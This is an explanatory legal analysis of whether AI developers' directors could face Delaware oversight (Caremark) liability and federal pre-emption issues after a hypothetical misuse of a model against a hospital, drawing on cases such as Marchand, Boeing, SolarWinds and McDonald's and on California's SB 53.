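Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law if Congress says so or if the two conflict. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress has not enacted a general law that overrides state rules for frontier AI. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, Congress dropped a proposed ban on state AI regulation in 2025, and 36 state attorneys general later opposed another proposal. Barmann noted that a comprehensive federal AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic had still not passed by 16 November 2026.

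President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of avoiding "50 discordant State" AI standards. The order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. An agency would need authority from Congress to pre-empt the statute, or a court ruling that it violates the Constitution or existing federal law.

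Even a federal decision not to regulate would usually not block the hospital's negligence claim. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman died after falling from a boat and hitting its propeller. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that her husband could still sue the engine's manufacturer under state law for not fitting a guard.

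A federal AI law could have a greater effect, depending on how Congress wrote it. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a driver claimed that her 1987 car was defective because it had no airbag. Federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and the Supreme Court held, five to four, that her claim conflicted with that choice. The claim failed even though the federal statute expressly preserved common-law liability. If a federal AI law let developers choose between two weeks of human testing and a shorter automated test, the hospital's developer could cite *Geier* to argue that a jury may not hold it liable for choosing the shorter test. It would still have to show that it had run that test properly.

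## How a policy bears on directors' duty of oversight

If the hospital wins, the developer pays and its shareholders bear the cost. Suppose the developer owes $20 million in compensation, $20 million in punitive damages, and a $2 million fine for breaking its published framework. A shareholder could argue that the directors should repay the company that $42 million because they failed to supervise the people who skipped the tests. The result would depend mostly on what the directors knew and whether they had tried to find out.

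The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law would apply to a claim that their directors breached their duty of oversight.

### Suing on the company's behalf

In a derivative suit, a shareholder enforces a claim that belongs to the company. Any money recovered normally goes to the company, so the hospital would receive none of it.

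A company's board usually decides whether the company sues anyone, and few boards would vote to sue their own members. Delaware therefore lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of being held liable. The shareholder must show this with specific facts in the complaint, before any discovery. Most oversight claims fail at this stage.

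The shareholder's suit could also defeat the company's defence against the hospital, because the shareholder has to argue much of what the hospital is arguing to show that the directors let the company break the law. Judges often pause derivative suits until the victims' cases are over.

### From Caremark to McDonald's

The duty of oversight is named after *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over charges that it rewarded doctors for sending it patients. Its board had adopted an ethics guide and an internal audit plan, and lawyers had advised that the company's contracts with doctors were legal. Chancellor William Allen thought the claims against the directors were weak and approved a settlement that included no money for the company. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate information and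 reporting system.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors had approved a compliance programme, assigned staff to run it, and received regular reports. They won, even though the programme had failed. The court recognised two ways in which directors can break the duty:

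- They make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring and reporting.
- They have a system but consciously fail to oversee it, for example by ignoring red flags, which are warning signs that reach them.

The Delaware Supreme Court let the first claim proceed past the complaint stage in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Three people had died in 2015 after eating Blue Bell products contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Managers had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014 alone, but the minutes of that year's board meetings contained no discussion of them. The directors did hear that an outside sanitation audit "went well". Chief Justice Strine (2019) wrote that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little besides ice cream. Yet Blue Bell's board allegedly had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers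 to report on it.

Later that year, a claim about red flags also survived. Clovis Oncology was testing a lung cancer drug under a trial protocol that allowed it to count only confirmed responses to treatment. Managers allegedly reported unconfirmed ones too, making the drug look more effective. In *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main court for corporate disputes, found that the board had a monitoring system. But the directors had allegedly seen reports that revealed the miscounting and done nothing. When the true figures came out, the company's shares fell about 70%.

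Boeing's shareholders brought both claims after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that after the first crash the directors accepted managers' assurances that the plane was safe. In 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed both claims against the directors to proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The court also relied on untrue public statements about how actively the board had monitored safety, because they suggested that the directors knew what they should have been doing. An AI company that publicly says its board closely supervises safety should therefore make sure that the board does so.

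In *In re McDonald's* (2023), the same court held that officers also have a duty of oversight, mainly within their areas of responsibility. Shareholders had sued McDonald's head of human resources, who allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and committed harassment himself. About five weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded once they learned of the problem. At an AI developer, the head of testing or the officer in charge of the safety policy could be liable for hiding a serious violation from the board.

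These rulings let claims proceed past the complaint but did not hold anyone liable. The first trial of a Caremark claim, against Blue Bell's leaders, ended only in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a result in the directors' favour "highly probable", but reported that their testimony about how warnings reached them had raised the court's eyebrows.

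### Why bad faith is hard to prove

Most large Delaware companies have a charter clause that excuses directors from paying damages for breaching their duty of care. Section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law permits this, and the clause covers even gross negligence. A shareholder who proves that the hospital developer's directors were grossly negligent would therefore recover no damages from them.

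The clause cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith, and *Stone* put breaches of the duty of oversight in that category. The clause therefore does not protect directors who knowingly neglect the duty, but the shareholder has to prove that they knew. Bad faith can mean intending to break the law, pursuing a purpose other than the company's interests, or deliberately failing to act despite a known duty to act. A director who reads a safety report, misunderstands it and approves a dangerous release has done none of these.

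Shareholders rarely have direct evidence of what directors were thinking, so they rely on inference. In the Blue Bell case, such an important subject was missing from the minutes for so long that the court could infer the directors had not tried to oversee it. That inference is harder to draw when the board discussed the subject at all, even poorly.

These claims are difficult for good reasons. Someone can nearly always find an ignored warning after a disaster, and people might refuse to serve on boards if every such warning could cost them their savings. The drawback is that directors who monitor just enough to create a record face little risk of liability. Officers have somewhat less protection, because Delaware does not let a charter exempt them from damages for gross negligence in a derivative suit.

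### Reports to the board as protection and as warnings

Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits, and underwent government inspections. Strine replied that these showed, at best, that managers were nominally following standard requirements, not that the board had any way of learning about food safety. A frontier safety policy that only contains instructions for testers would help an AI company's directors just as little. The directors would need evidence that test results and violations reach the board.

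Anthropic's *RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy* describes one way for information about possible safety violations to reach the board. Anyone who suspects that Anthropic has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy can submit a report through an outside platform, anonymously if they wish. The report normally goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees that policy, but someone who does not trust the officer can send it to the board instead. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, noted that outside research partners and evaluators also seem to be able to use the system. Under the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends.

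Regular updates would be good evidence against the first Caremark claim, since Blue Bell's board lacked them. A weakness is that one executive decides which cases are substantial enough to mention. If that executive wrongly treats a serious violation as trivial, the directors will probably escape liability because they never heard about it, but the public will be no safer.

The updates could also be evidence for the second claim, because once the officer has told the board that the company released a model without a promised test, the directors cannot say they did not know. But a broken rule is only sometimes a red flag in the legal sense. According to a law firm's note, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company and closely relate to the harm that followed, and the directors must consciously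 ignore it.

The lapses that Anthropic disclosed in 2024, such as finishing a round of evaluations three days late, would probably not meet that test. A report that the company had quietly turned off its filter for malware requests might meet it if someone then used the model to write malware. Many small lapses could together meet it too, because a board that hears four times in a year that the misuse tests were incomplete has reason to think that the testing system is failing.

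Boeing's second case shows how much regular reporting can protect directors. In 2021, the company's directors settled the suit over the crashes by agreeing to change how the board worked and to a $237.5 million payment to Boeing, which their insurers covered. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of directors, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. In January 2024, a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Federal regulators then alleged 97 failures to comply with federal requirements at Boeing and its supplier Spirit.

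Shareholders sued again and said the board had ignored dozens of red flags. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The directors had received many reports about defective parts, missing records and inexperienced workers, along with descriptions of how managers were responding. Zurn found that none of the reports had warned of ongoing violations of law or a risk of serious harm to the company that required the board to act, and that much of the reporting was unrelated to the cause of the blowout.

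Yim, Cohen and Weiden take the view stated in their title, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. The reforms improved the directors' legal position but did not prevent the blowout, so a sceptic could say that the ruling rewards boards for collecting paperwork. Still, the reports showed managers trying to fix the problems they described. An AI company's board would have a much weaker defence if it learned of skipped tests at every meeting and never heard of or asked for a plan to complete them.

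In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that directors cannot consciously disregard a warning they never receive, but may have to respond to signs that the monitoring itself is failing. Matera's examples include fewer alerts and a mismatch between an AI monitor's results and whistleblower complaints. This matters for a developer that uses AI to search its own logs for misconduct, as Anthropic planned to do. If the monitor finds nothing for six months while outside evaluators keep finding problems, the board should ask whether the monitor works.

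A board that arranges not to hear about the company's central danger exposes its directors to the first Caremark claim, so it would be risky for directors to ask for fewer reports to avoid creating red flags. A company may sometimes reduce its liability by not studying a risk, but its directors have less to gain from ignorance.

### Why breaking a voluntary policy may not be enough

The biggest obstacle for the shareholders of an AI developer is a court decision about the Russian hack of SolarWinds. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, and SolarWinds' shares fell by almost 40%. Shareholders alleged that the board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the discovery of the attack.

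Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity. One received a briefing in February 2019 and planned another discussion, which never took place. Neither committee reported to the full board on the subject. An outsider had warned the company's technology staff about the password "solarwinds123", but nobody alleged that the directors knew about it.

In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder suit against SolarWinds directors. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock distinguished business risk from violations of positive law, meaning statutes and regulations in force. Deciding how much to spend on preventing crime by outsiders is normally a business judgment, and he was reluctant to review such judgments after a disaster. The shareholders had cited cybersecurity guidance from the SEC and the New York Stock Exchange,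 but neither was a law on how SolarWinds had to protect its systems.

Glasscock could imagine an extreme case in which directors would be liable for overlooking a business risk, although no Delaware court had yet imposed liability for that alone. He dismissed this suit because the company had a minimal reporting system and nothing showed that the directors had acted in bad faith. The committees' performance was "far from ideal", he wrote, but they were real committees that met.

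The decision would help the hospital developer's directors if the testing promise were purely voluntary. Skipping the second week would break the company's own rule but no law, and the directors could describe the length of testing as a business decision. They could add that a criminal had caused the harm. In an earlier data breach case, the same court stressed that Marriott was the victim of a crime and had not committed one.

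That last argument is weaker for an AI developer. The hackers broke into Marriott's own systems, whereas the attacker in the hospital case used the developer's product to hurt someone else. Blue Bell did not intend to harm anyone either, but food safety laws already applied to its factories, so shareholders could point to a legal violation.

### Whether laws that bind a company to its framework close the gap

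Breaking a safety policy may be the legal violation shareholders need, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If the framework includes the two weeks of misuse testing, skipping a week violates the statute. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post, argues that the board's duty to oversee self-improving AI rests partly on compliance with SB 53 for the developers it covers. The post advises company lawyers to present the safety of such systems to directors as a legal obligation, because presenting it as a matter of efficiency would make a case look more like SolarWinds'.

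The strongest support for this view is the Delaware courts' rule that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly having it break the law for profit. In the hospital example, the developer's expected fine was a quarter of what it saved by skipping the steps. Directors may make this kind of financial comparison when choosing between two lawful tests, but not when deciding whether to obey a statute.

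*Clovis* also supports the shareholders' case. The company had designed its own drug trial, and federal rules then required it to follow the protocol, so a breach of a document the company had written could support an oversight claim. Unlike the food safety rules in *Marchand*, SB 53 also addresses boards directly. It requires large developers to give employees who manage serious safety risks an anonymous way to report violations and dangers. Developers must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, and a board that never received any might have trouble explaining why.

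The counter-argument is that SB 53 makes the company's promise legally binding, but the underlying decision is still a business judgment. A developer can lawfully publish a four-day testing period and keep to it. Even after promising two weeks, it can publish a shorter period with a justification. A judge might think that a breach is weak evidence of directors' disloyalty if the company could have avoided it by publishing a revised policy. Federal regulators could examine Clovis's protocol and stop its trial, whereas nobody in California has to approve a developer's framework.

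Vague wording also helps directors. Zurn quoted an earlier judge's remark that "business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." It is easy to tell whether a company has kept a promise of two weeks, but harder to tell whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk as promised, even when a statute requires the company to keep that promise. Directors are not acting in bad faith if they honestly believe that the safeguards are sufficient or that an unclear passage does not apply. OpenAI's directors could make this argument about the disputed rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company itself called ambiguous.

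SB 53 therefore probably closes the gap for directors who knowingly approve a breach of a clear promise. It is much less useful against a board that adopts a weak framework and follows it, or one that never learns of a breach despite reasonable reporting. The directors won the second Boeing case despite extensive federal regulation.

The distinction also limits what directors can learn from Anthropic's reporting system. The system covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls a "voluntary framework", while the company's commitments under SB 53 are in its Frontier Compliance Framework. A report to the board may therefore show that the company breached its policy without showing whether it broke the law. A sensible director would ask at the meeting whether it did and have the answer recorded in the minutes.

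### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a benefit to society. Delaware requires their directors to balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The hospital would be among those affected after the attack, but it could not sue on that ground because, under the statute, directors owe such outsiders no duty.

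Shareholders can enforce the balancing requirement only if they own enough of the company. An honest failure to balance does not count as bad faith unless the charter says so. If the hospital developer were a public benefit corporation, its directors could more easily defend an expensive delay for further testing than an ordinary board could. They could also claim that they balanced the interests when they approved the early release.

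The charter could matter more as evidence. A company formed to develop AI safely would struggle to argue that safety is a side issue its board could leave to others. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that, on safety and security issues, the new company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If records showed that OpenAI's directors had shortened a safety test to protect revenue, a shareholder could argue, without relying on SB 53, that they had knowingly acted for a forbidden purpose.

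Neither a company's public benefit nor its mission excuses lawbreaking. A board must obey SB 53 even if it sincerely believes the world will be better off with its company ahead of its rivals.

### What shareholders can learn from board records

A shareholder needs specific facts before suing. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect certain company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected misconduct. The Blue Bell plaintiff used this right to obtain the minutes that never mentioned listeria.

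Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. They can generally see board and committee minutes, and materials that directors received in connection with board actions, but they usually can't get emails or internal memos. To get other specific records, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

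The wording about "actions" fits oversight claims poorly, because the shareholder often complains that the board took no action. Suppose the hospital developer's directors received the memo, said nothing and moved on to the next item. The company could argue that it need not produce the memo because the board did not act on it. The shareholder would reply that the board made a decision by letting the release go ahead. Minutes that mention the memo would show that the directors received it, but not what it said.

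The amendments give companies a reason to keep formal minutes, because a court can order a company without them to produce the closest equivalent. They also make the content of the minutes more important. An entry reading "The board discussed safety" helps the directors a little, but one recording that they asked why testing had stopped after four days, and required the company to finish it before release, would help them much more.

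Shareholders may also find facts without using Section 220, so it matters most when nobody else has sued yet. If the hospital obtained the memo in discovery and used it at trial, a shareholder could probably quote it in a derivative complaint. A shareholder could probably also quote a state's complaint or an auditor's published findings.

### What a stock listing changes

If Anthropic completes its planned share offering, many more people will be able to bring a derivative suit, because owning one share is usually enough. But a derivative plaintiff must normally have owned shares when the alleged wrong happened, so someone who first buys shares at the listing could not sue over an earlier failure of oversight. In the SolarWinds case, the court assumed for a similar reason that only events after the listing could count.

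A stock exchange listing also makes it easier for shareholders to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing requirement. While the company is private, shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of it, which would be $10 billion worth of shares if the company were worth $500 billion. Once it is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

A listed company must tell investors how its board oversees risk, and since 2023 the SEC has also required it to describe the board's oversight of cybersecurity threats and to disclose material attacks. These rules are positive law, so directors who knowingly let the company ignore them are in a different position from SolarWinds' directors, who faced only guidance on managing the risk. (Investors who lose money because of a false statement may have their own claims.) But the rules govern disclosure and do not specify how long an AI developer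 must test a model.

Companies can reduce the risk of derivative suits by incorporating in another state. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit. At a $500 billion company, 3% would be $15 billion of shares. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) quotes a lawyer who thought that a decision in favour of Blue Bell's directors could help Delaware's courts compete with those of Texas and Nevada. A decision against the directors could encourage more companies to leave Delaware.

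### If the memo reached the board

Suppose the hospital developer is a Delaware corporation with nine directors. A week before the release, all nine read the memo, which said that stopping after four days would break the published framework but let the company launch before a competitor. They approved the release.

If SB 53 covers the promise, this is close to the strongest oversight case a shareholder could bring. The directors knew that the company would break a clear legal requirement, and they allowed it for profit. The charter clause would not protect them. The shareholder would still have to connect the breach to the attack, as the hospital must.

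If the promise was voluntary, the claim is much weaker. The board weighed a delay against a risk, and *Bingle* suggests a court would leave that decision alone even if it turned out badly. The shareholder would need stronger evidence, such as a warning in the memo that testers had already used the model to break into a copy of a hospital network. Directors who disregarded that warning would be ignoring a serious and specific danger to the company, but a court would still have to decide whether a business risk can support the claim.

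The result also depends on how the memo presented the decision. If the company's lawyer had advised that automated tests satisfied the framework, the directors could argue that they relied on that advice in good faith, which Delaware law allows. If the memo was deep in the meeting papers and nobody read it, the directors were careless, and the charter clause excuses carelessness.

The number of directors who saw the memo also matters. If it went only to a safety committee of three on a board of nine, the other six could probably decide impartially whether the company should sue those three. The shareholder needs at least five directors who could not decide impartially, so the suit would probably fail, however badly the committee behaved.

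### If the memo never reached the board

Directors cannot consciously ignore a memo they did not know about, so the shareholder would instead have to show that the board had made no real effort to learn about safety.

Suppose the board had a safety committee that met every quarter and required managers to report every exception to the testing policy, but the head of the release team left this exception out of the report. The directors would almost certainly win if sued, because they had made the effort the law requires, even though the monitoring system failed. A suit against the head of the release team would have better prospects if that person counts as an officer, since *McDonald's* requires officers to pass serious warnings upwards. The board would normally decide whether to bring that suit, and it might well want to in this case.

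Now suppose that the developer had published a detailed policy but its board had no safety committee, no regular discussion of testing and no rule about reporting exceptions. The directors heard about the model only in presentations on sales and launch dates. These facts are close to the allegations against Blue Bell, and a company that sells little besides AI models could hardly deny that their safety is central to its business. The published policy would make the directors' position worse, because it would show that the company had recognised the danger of misuse while its board had set up no way to hear about it.

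Even then, the directors could cite *Bingle* and argue that misuse by criminals is a business risk. The shareholder would have a better answer if SB 53 applied to the developer, because the board would also have had no way to learn whether the company was obeying the law. A single briefing on misuse testing might weaken the claim. SolarWinds' directors won with little more than that, although they could also point to two committees responsible for the subject.
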